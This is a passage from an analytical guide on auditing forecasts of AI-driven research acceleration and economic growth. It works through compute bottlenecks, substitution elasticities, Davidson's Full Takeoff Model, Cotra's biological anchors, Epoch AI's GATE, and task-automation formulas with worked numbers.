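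Amdahl's law assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. At zero, the proportions are fixed. Below one, whatever is scarce limits output, and above one, plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other. If unlimited AI labour does the automated tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research effort can rise by at most:

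(1 / share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

If people still do 10 percent of tasks, output can rise at most tenfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0, as in Amdahl's law, and at most a hundredfold when σ is 0.5.

The share of research work left to people is also likely to shrink. Tadepalli estimates how quickly using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's tasks, AI would automate about 60 percent of the work still left to people with each doubling of the horizon. Two doublings would cut a 10 percent share to 1.6 percent and raise the Amdahl ceiling from 10 to about 60. Actual research may include more long tasks than METR's test, but a forecaster who cites human-only work as the bottleneck should explain why its share would stay large.

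### Too little computing power for experiments

Even if AI did all the thinking, labs would need chips to test its ideas by training trial models. Economists usually describe such a pair of inputs with this equation, shown here for equal shares:

research input = (½ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

C is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, including AI labour. Both start at 1. If σ is below one and labour grows without limit while C stays fixed, research input can rise to at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

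| Elasticity of substitution | Tenfold labour | Thousandfold labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no ceiling |

Research therefore speeds up by a factor of at most 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and at most 16 at 0.8, before allowing for duplicated work. With a λ of 0.5, the growth rate of technology at that moment rises by a factor of at most about 1.4 and 4, respectively. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, the limits on the research speedup fall from 2 and 16 to 1.5 and about 5.

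An auditor can apply the equation to the forecast that algorithmic efficiency will keep tripling every year after AI raises research labour tenfold. With equal shares and a λ of 0.5, the growth rate stays within 10 percent of its old level only if σ is about 0.2 or less. So the forecaster must believe that experiments and researchers can barely substitute for each other.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how labs respond to prices. If computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, and labs respond by using much more computing power per researcher, the two are easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations.

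Treating raw computing power as the input gave a σ of 2.58. Counting instead the experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its best models gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second measure allows for the possibility that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The results differ because the price of a computation fell sharply, while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages.

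We can't tell from the data which version is right. Labs rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the near-zero estimate depends on how headcounts changed with prices. Any constant ratio would give the same σ, but few people outside the labs know whether the ratio was constant.

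Smaller experiments could also ease the bottleneck. A lab that can learn the same thing from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI researchers would be no better than people at designing such experiments. If AI researchers were better, the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips. Until someone measures this, a forecaster can defend a σ close to zero or well above one, but should state which one the forecast assumes.

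### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Computing power could limit progress in another way if better algorithms help only in large training runs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the innovations responsible.

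Researchers trained small language models with and without certain innovations and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9-fold improvement over an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before the transformer. This is less than the 21.7-fold improvement obtained by multiplying their separate effects, because their benefits overlap.

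Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated a total efficiency improvement of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that improvement came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and training data. Both innovations help more as training runs grow.

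This could greatly lower r, the returns to research, for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as annual efficiency growth of 2.5-fold at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research input grows 2.5-fold a year, r is 1 at the largest scale and about 0.44 at small scale. A forecaster could therefore accept the historical record and still deny that software progress would accelerate without more chips.

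The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data or anything developed after 2023, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked in data on published models for innovations whose benefits grow with scale, and found that they contributed little.

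Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, but suggest that this happened because labs were scaling up. A lab with fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do. Nobody knows how many it would find, so the small-scale rate may underestimate what AI researchers could achieve.

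### Research that can't happen all at once

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over. The λ in the standard research equation allows for duplicated work, but the equation still implies that enough researchers could achieve any rate of progress.

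Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore caps useful research input at the amount that existing tools can divide up and coordinate. If those tools could handle only three times today's number of researchers, a tenfold rise would count as threefold. With a λ of 0.5, the growth rate of technology would then rise by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.2.

Over longer periods, the important question is how fast the cap rises:

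- If it rises at least as fast as research input, the standard results still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell also gives reasons to expect a high cap for AI. Copies of one model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so the number of researchers a project can use could make a large one-time jump. AI researchers could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without a larger team.

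No one has measured the cap. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train faster, and finding the point where extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test that METR ran on that problem. Spending more on an agent stopped helping after a few thousand dollars, while returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. That suggests a low cap for current agents, but the agent result comes from a single run, and METR varied the budget, not the number of agents.

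### A growing backlog of untested ideas

In many sciences, people still have to test ideas in a laboratory. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, more than 2,600 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with one of the study's leaders.

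In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours would allow about 21 percent more work. The backlog suggests that the number of tested results has risen by less. But a backlog grows whenever idea generation speeds up more than testing, even if testing has also become faster. Scientists with more hypotheses than they can test could also choose the most promising ones and make more discoveries per experiment. The survey therefore shows where a bottleneck is forming, but not how much it slows science down.

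Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates how much bottlenecks limit research, using 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models, a survey and an economic model. With current AI capabilities, research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output would rise up to 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. For comparison, Amdahl's law gives a 16-fold ceiling when about 6 percent of the work isn't sped up.

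A shortage of laboratory time can help explain a forecast of slow TFP growth, since many useful technologies need physical tests. It is a poor explanation for slow AI progress, because most AI experiments run on computers.

### How strong the AI research loop is in 2026

Each of these bottlenecks would weaken the effect of better AI on research. An auditor can also estimate that effect directly, without knowing which bottleneck is responsible. Cunningham and colleagues do this by putting numbers into their three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

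- **Returns to research:** they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- **Effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities:** they use 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and on this estimate a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
- **Effect of capabilities on research effort:** they have almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how large it would need to be.

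Progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by more than about 15 percent, because that increase multiplied by 6.5 must exceed 1. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period, and for the end they use a survey in which Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 4^(1/16) is about 1.09. Reaching the threshold would have required about a 12-fold gain.

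The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It is self-reported, and total research effort rises by less than people's speed at their own tasks, because research also needs experiments. Correcting for either problem would put the loop further below the threshold.

The threshold is less certain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for other estimates of this rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, still assuming that research inputs triple each year.

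| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest training runs) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold (all improvements, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a 9 percent gain would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If inputs are growing faster, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

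Cunningham and colleagues think the gain in research productivity per point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year of progress. If AI doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the gain over those last four would be about 19 percent per point. They also cite an Anthropic test of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

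Tadepalli's calibration is closer to the threshold. It uses trends in AI progress instead of staff reports, and it requires that both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work AI gets from each chip improve fast enough. If only the first improved, a lab would just spread the same computing power over more tasks. Both estimates must exceed 1, and the central values are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. Both exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs.

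Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent figure as the probability of acceleration, because the data are too poor. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. The more robust result is that the work AI gets from each chip was the weaker of the two factors in 80 percent of draws. A forecaster who doubts acceleration therefore has a better case if they cite this efficiency rather than tasks AI will never learn.

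### Measured and self-reported productivity

Experiments have found smaller gains from AI than surveys have. In the best-known experiment, METR's 2025 trial, AI made experienced open-source developers slower. The trial used AI tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, but it supports the assumption that the gain started from around zero.

The table shows what more recent figures would imply if the whole gain had come over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues collected all of these figures.

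| Evidence | Reported change | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| METR survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold, self-reported | 2–4% |
| Anthropic staff survey, 2026 | about 4-fold, self-reported | 9% |
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8-fold, measured | 14% |

All three are below the 15 percent threshold. The code figure comes closest, but it is the least like research output. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and AI may write longer code than a person would. The seven hours a week that Codreanu and colleagues report would be a much smaller gain than any of these, but the scientists they studied come from many fields, and few are likely to have used AI as intensively as Anthropic's staff.

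A larger figure appeared in November 2026, when a Chinese press report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), said that a METR investigation had found a 12-fold productivity gain among Anthropic staff who used an unreleased model. Measured from early 2025, even this gain would reach the threshold only if the model scored no more than about 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 already scores that much higher. The recent trend could still exceed the threshold if the rise from fourfold to 12-fold came with a score increase of less than about seven points. That would be a reason to redo the calibration, but the figure is second-hand, and self-reports of a 12-fold gain have the same weaknesses as those of a fourfold gain.

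### Keeping the scarce input scarce

Using a bottleneck to explain missing acceleration is coherent when the forecaster names the scarce input and assumes the same scarcity in every other prediction. Many forecasts fail this test because the forecaster uses the bottleneck to explain slow research but ignores it elsewhere.

Computing power is the easiest example. If σ is 0.5 and AI labour is unlimited, research input still rises in proportion to computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If experiments keep their share of those chips, research input grows at the same rate, which is faster than staff numbers have grown at the leading labs. So a forecaster who attributes slow progress to a shortage of chips, or to better algorithms needing larger training runs, must also expect the supply of chips to grow slowly.

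Other defences can conflict with the capability claim. An economist who thinks AI researchers would be too hard to coordinate should explain how AI agents could still run a film studio, as they do in the rapid scenario from Karger and colleagues. Slow laboratory work is a less convincing explanation even in the moderate scenario, where automated labs with human assistants rapidly improve solar cells. Testing could still be the bottleneck in medicine, where trials have to follow patients for years, but then the forecast should show fast progress in materials and slow progress in drugs.

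A shortage of experimental computing power should also show up in prices. With equal starting shares and a σ of 0.5, a tenfold rise in research labour increases computing power's share of research income from 50 to 91 percent, if each input is paid its marginal product. A forecaster who relies on this bottleneck should expect researchers' pay to fall steeply relative to the price of computing power. If the forecaster also predicts that AI labs will compete ever harder for human researchers, they need another explanation for the missing acceleration.

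## Using compute-based takeoff models to find inputs that were held fixed

Even a forecast from a detailed computer model can leave out a feedback loop. An auditor can look for such omissions by checking which of the model's inputs the predicted AI would change before the forecast date.

### Trends that ignore AI in the biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" (summarised in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*) treats computing power as the main limit on AI progress. Cotra asked when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

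Cotra first estimated how many computing operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using the human brain as a guide. The lowest estimate, about 10^28 operations, starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. The highest, about 10^41, covers all the computation that neurons have performed over evolutionary history. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates that assume a neural network doing about as much computation per second as a brain, with central values from 10^32 to 10^37. Cotra assigned a 10 percent probability to all the estimates being too low.

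The other inputs are trends from outside the model:

| Input | Cotra's assumption | How earlier AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The computing power needed halves every 2 to 3 years | AI does some of the research |
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years, then levels off after a millionfold fall | AI helps design and make chips |
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | AI earns money and attracts investors |
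| GDP | Grows 3% a year | AI does paid work |

Multiplying the first three trends gives the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches its cap, and about 1.8-fold a year after that. The median date for transformative AI is 2052.

None of these trends responds to AI. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a model trained with a thousandth of the required amount would arrive nearly eight years before the transformative one. That earlier model might already do a lot of AI research, but algorithms in Cotra's forecast keep improving at the old pace for those eight years. This amounts to assuming that AI adds almost nothing to research, chip production or GDP until it is transformative.

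### How the Full Takeoff Model makes the trends respond

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, replaced these trends with the Full Takeoff Model, which repeats the same calculation for each short period of time. It starts with the largest training run:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

The model then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson's best guess is that AI could automate 20 percent of tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36, which is 10,000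 times as many. The model interpolates between these two points.

Next, AI labour enters production. In a simplified version of the model, if AI automates a share f of tasks, it multiplies output by a factor between:

1 / (1 − f) and 1 / (1 − f)³

The lower figure applies if AI only matches what people used to produce on the automated tasks, while those people move to the remaining tasks. The higher figure is Tadepalli's ceiling for unlimited AI labour, with an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds.

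| Share of tasks automated | Lowest effect on output | Highest effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

The full model also includes tasks that only machines and equipment can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work would raise GDP only about sixfold if the amount of equipment stayed the same.

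Hardware and software research have equations of the same form as production, so AI labour speeds up research too. An idea production function then turns the research into progress. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research gives about five doublings of computing power per dollar, and each doubling on software research gives about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency.

Finally, economic growth pays for bigger training runs. If AI raises GDP growth from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest run grows four percentage points faster. Investment also surges once AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks, a point Davidson calls the "wake-up". Higher spending and better technology raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the calculation repeats.

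Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Among the runs that reached full automation of cognitive tasks by 2100, the median takeoff, which Davidson defines as the time from 20 to 100 percent automation, was 2.9 years, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043. (The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045, presumably from another version.) These figures describe what AI could do, and firms might take much longer to use it.

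The Full Takeoff Model still has exogenous inputs. According to its description, workforce size and total factor productivity (TFP) follow trends set outside the model. Davidson included AI's contribution to research on chips and AI software but not to any other research. A GDP forecast from the model therefore omits the gains from any new drugs or materials that AI scientists would discover. Davidson also guessed how fast investment would grow after the wake-up, so those growth rates don't depend on how profitable AI turns out to be.

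### Running a model with the feedback on and off

An auditor can measure an omission by running the same model twice:

1. List the model's inputs, and mark those that are constant or follow an outside trend.
2. Pick out the ones that the predicted AI would change before the forecast date.
3. Run a version of the model in which AI affects those inputs.
4. Set AI's effect on them to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and run it again.
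5. Read the difference between the two results as the size of the omission.

Davidson reports both runs for the best-guess settings. Takeoff lasts about 12 years without AI automation and about 5 years with it.

| | Feedback off | Feedback on |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross the 10,000-fold gap | 12 years | 5 years |
| Average growth in effective compute | 2.2-fold a year | 6.3-fold a year |
| Total growth after 5 years, at the average pace | 46-fold | 10,000-fold |

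Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2030, and extends trends that leave out AI's own contribution to AI progress. The forecaster would expect full automation in 2042. Including that contribution in Davidson's model moves the date to 2035, so the omission makes the forecast seven years too late if the model's other settings are right.

A forecaster without a model can estimate this by hand, using two assumptions. The first is that research goes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast once AI has automated a share f of it. The second is that f rises linearly from 20 to 100 percent with the logarithm of effective compute across the gap. Each step then takes (1 − f) times as long as it would without AI. That fraction falls from 0.8 to 0, so it averages 0.4, and the 12 years shrink to 4.8. The close match with the full model is partly luck, because the shortcut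 leaves out both the extra work of unlimited AI labour and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With a λ of 0.5, to allow for duplicated research, the estimate rises to about 7 years.

Most of the acceleration comes late in takeoff. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that AI research would go only about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast when AI could automate 20 percent of tasks in the wider economy. The two runs therefore probably won't differ much in the first year or two.

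The auditor should also check exactly which effects "off" removes. Davidson's 12-year run still includes the surge of investment after the wake-up, so it describes a world in which AI attracts investment but does no work. The seven-year difference therefore measures only the effect of AI labour. To audit a forecast that also ignores investors' reactions, as Cotra's does, the auditor would have to switch off the surge as well.

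The effects of separate loops can't be added together. If investment doubles research effort and AI labour doubles it again, research effort quadruples, and neither effect alone accounts for the increase. An auditor should therefore run the model with all the loops off, as well as with each one off in turn.

Comparing two different models is less reliable. The Full Takeoff Model's median date is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 Davidson gives for biological anchors, with the same estimates of how much training AI needs. But Davidson also assumed higher spending on the largest training runs and allowed AI to make up for less training by thinking for longer, so the ten-year difference does not isolate the effect of what Cotra's fixed trends left out.

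### The settings that matter most

Davidson varied each input separately and found that the effective compute needed for full automation affects takeoff speed the most. In a second set of random runs, Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 operations. This shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 to 1.7 years and moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to 2034.

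The second most important input is the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation. The evidence for its size is weak:

- The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which makes it roughly 100,000-fold.
- Language models seem likely to master some benchmarks with about 10,000 times less training compute than others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do.
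- Among humans, slightly bigger brains go with slightly higher IQ scores. Extrapolating this "heroically", as Davidson puts it, gives a gap of about 100-fold.

Davidson chose 10,000-fold but considers anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible. No experiment has measured how effective compute relates to the share of tasks AI can do, so this central part of the model is a judgement.

Leaving out feedback can also distort a forecast more when the gap is wide, because partly capable AI then contributes for many years. Rising investment alone would carry AI across a 100-fold gap in two to three years, which leaves little time for AI labour to help.

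The next most important inputs are how much researchers duplicate each other's work and the returns to software research. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that the explosive acceleration disappeared in the public version of the model when extra researchers added almost nothing, or when tasks AI couldn't do held up nearly all research. If the two runs differ greatly, an auditor should repeat them with pessimistic values for both inputs.

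Astral Codex Ten also raised the concern that a modeller with 16 main parameters and about 50 others can unintentionally keep adjusting them until the answer looks sensible. Davidson's date of 2043 was close to what many people in the field already believed. The concern applies less to the three-year takeoff, since there was no popular estimate for it to match.

### What GATE adds

Davidson set the growth of investment by hand. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), investment responds to what AI is expected to earn. An imaginary planner decides how much the world consumes and how much it invests in chips, research and ordinary capital, aiming to give people the most valuable consumption over time. A large expected payoff from AI therefore leads to more investment today.

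To stop the planner from buying unlimited chips at once, *GATE* includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive. If x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, each unit costs this many times its normal price:

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

Epoch AI uses values of χ above 2. If a is 1 and χ is 3, for example, the price per unit is 1.1 times normal when the stock expands by 10 percent, 2.3 times normal when it doubles, and 7 times normal when it quadruples. The stock loses about 30 percent of its computing power each year as chips fail or become obsolete.

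In the model, investment in computing can exceed 10 percent of world GDP, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. While AI automates the economy, growth is 6 to 60 percent a year, or 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 percent. With the default settings, the planner immediately invests 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, in AI. Epoch AI calls this prediction unrealistic.

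GATE's default planner knows in advance that the investment will pay off. Users can add uncertainty about AI progress, research benefits that investors can't capture, and displaced workers who don't find new jobs. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that even with all three, world output grows 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. This test complements the feedback test by varying obstacles to growth. It suggests that these particular obstacles aren't enough to bring GATE's forecast down to ordinary growth.

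Epoch AI invited outside reviews of GATE. Greenblatt, in *GATE review*, thinks it improves on earlier models in how it represents AI earnings funding more chip factories. Golub, in *GATE review*, expects it to be influential but calls its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running models controversial. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the outputs aren't its forecasts and that some could be optimisation errors. It suggests changing the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists, which is good advice for auditors using the model.

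GATE also omits technological progress outside AI, which makes its growth forecasts too low, but it lets AI replace all human labour without robots, which makes them too high. Its research input is money, so AI speeds up research by making the world richer and increasing research budgets, but a dollar doesn't buy more research when AI researchers become cheaper than people. In Davidson's model, AI labour adds to research directly, so switching off reinvestment in GATE wouldn't measure the same omission as Davidson's two runs.

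### Coherent models with the wrong inputs

A model can include every important feedback loop and still be far off because one input is wrong. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post by John Crox, compared the Full Takeoff Model's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. Effective compute for the largest training runs had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold under the model's original settings. Crox also lowered the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations.

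| Settings | Predicted date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

Together, the changes move the date by about 11 years, more than the seven years that feedback saves in Davidson's best-guess runs. Comparing runs with the feedback on and off would not have revealed either problem.

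Much of the error in growth came from algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces it to Cotra's reliance on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and Davidson kept that cautious assumption. Algorithmic efficiency actually grew about threefold a year, compared with the forecasts' 1.3-fold. Cotra had warned readers that this was the input that had received the least thought. (Astral Codex Ten says that the forecasts expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that is its figure for the actual growth of computing power without better algorithms.)

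Crox's lower training requirement is more debatable. Crox estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 percent. Starting from the effective compute of those systems, Crox used Davidson's assumptions about the gap to calculate the requirement for full automation. A wider gap therefore delays full automation in Crox's version but brings it forward in Davidson's model, where the requirement for full automation is fixed and a wider gap means useful AI arrives sooner. An auditor who varies the gap has to check which end of it the modeller fixed.

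Crox's year-by-year scenarios also reintroduce a fixed input. To control the numbers more precisely, Crox moved them to a spreadsheet without most of the model's feedback loops, and added AI's contribution by hand only close to full automation. Crox acknowledges that this slightly underestimates earlier progress. Even so, in the fastest scenario AI could do every task by the end of 2026, which was too early.

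Correcting the inputs also changes how much error comes from leaving out AI labour. If effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, which depends on whether developers can keep paying for it, it crosses a 10,000-fold gap in about 3.7 years with the feedback off and, by the hand calculation, in about 1.5 years with it on. Leaving out AI labour then makes the forecast about two years too late instead of seven. An auditor should therefore update a model's inputs before using it to measure what another forecast leaves out.

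## Checking predicted capability against predicted output

To turn a capability claim into a GDP forecast, a forecaster has to make five estimates. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. AI can do tasks that make up 40 percent of business costs.
2. Firms adopt it for half of those tasks, or 20 percent of costs.
3. It halves the cost of each task, so total costs fall by 10 percent and TFP rises by about 11 percent.
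4. Higher productivity makes more equipment worth buying. In the textbook growth model, with labour earning two-thirds of income, output eventually rises by about 17 percent.
5. AI also raises research input by half. With returns to research (r) of 0.3, TFP eventually rises by another 13 percent.

Low forecasts usually rely on the first three steps, which are simple multiplication, while forecasts of explosive growth depend on the feedback loops in the last two steps.

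### The sum behind the low estimates

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, that AI will raise TFP by less than 1 percent in a decade, uses only the first three steps. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), it applies Hulten's theorem, under which a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by the size of the gain times the activity's share of the economy. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so a 10 percent productivity gain there raises TFP by about 0.2 percent.

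The theorem works only for small changes, because firms usually do more of a task when it gets much cheaper. Suppose a task that takes 20 percent of costs becomes 90 percent cheaper, and workers can move freely between tasks. TFP rises by 22 percent if firms keep the same mix of tasks, by 34 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by 58 percent if it is 1. The correction is large for human-level AI but very small for Acemoglu's estimate, which assumes savings of about a quarter on about 5 percent of tasks.

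The sum also assumes a fixed list of tasks that AI can do. Aghion and Bunel, who get a much higher estimate from the same method, start from the tasks that GPT-4 could perform with supporting software. That list is a poor guide to what AI could do in 2034. Karger and colleagues summarise Aghion and Bunel as saying that the gains would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas, which is the fifth step.

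Acemoglu's forecast is therefore coherent with the limited AI it describes. A forecaster who expects human-level AI can't borrow the growth number.

### When the tasks left to people limit output

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as the latest stage of automation and ask what happens when tasks complement one another. As machines make automated tasks cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still slow and expensive, which economists call a Baumol effect. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that this effect could limit growth even if machines did nearly everything. It also helps explain how automation could continue for so long without raising the growth rate.

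Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for an extreme case, in which machines become unlimitedly productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows how many times larger the economy becomes. Jones and Tonetti calculate the first two rows, and the last row extends their formula to all paid work.

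| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All paid work, two-thirds of GDP | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, so even unlimited cognitive work would add only 19 percent to GDP. (Their draft says 18 percent, but the formula gives 19.)

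Forecasters who quote the 19 percent gain should know that it assumes "nothing else changes", so the people who used to do the cognitive work produce nothing elsewhere. If they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1 / (1 − s), and the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be 78 percent. Some of these people would be less productive in the remaining tasks, so the true gain is probably between 19 and 78 percent.

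### What the economists' rapid scenario implies

Running the formula backwards gives the assumption implied by the survey by Karger and colleagues. With rapid AI progress, the median economist expects annual growth of 3.3 percent in the late 2020s and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5 percent in both periods in the overall forecast. If the gap widens steadily in between, rapid progress makes the economy of 2050 about 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast.

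Neither paper contains the next calculation, which combines the survey's medians with Jones and Tonetti's formula. With a σ of 0.5 and no added capital, the exponent is 1, so:

1 / (1 − s) = 1.25, which gives s = 20%

The forecast is equivalent to unlimited productivity in tasks worth 20 percent of spending, with no effect on anything else. Other assumptions give other shares:

| Elasticity of substitution | Freed workers produce nothing elsewhere | Freed workers and equipment all move to other tasks |
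|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 5% |

The overall forecast already includes some AI progress. Compared with the slow scenario, the economy is about 40 percent larger, which raises the 20 percent figure to 29 percent.

In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work alone is worth about a third of GDP, so the predicted 20 percent looks low, especially two decades later. The two predictions don't contradict each other yet, because the scenario only requires AI to match human costs, which is far from unlimited productivity.

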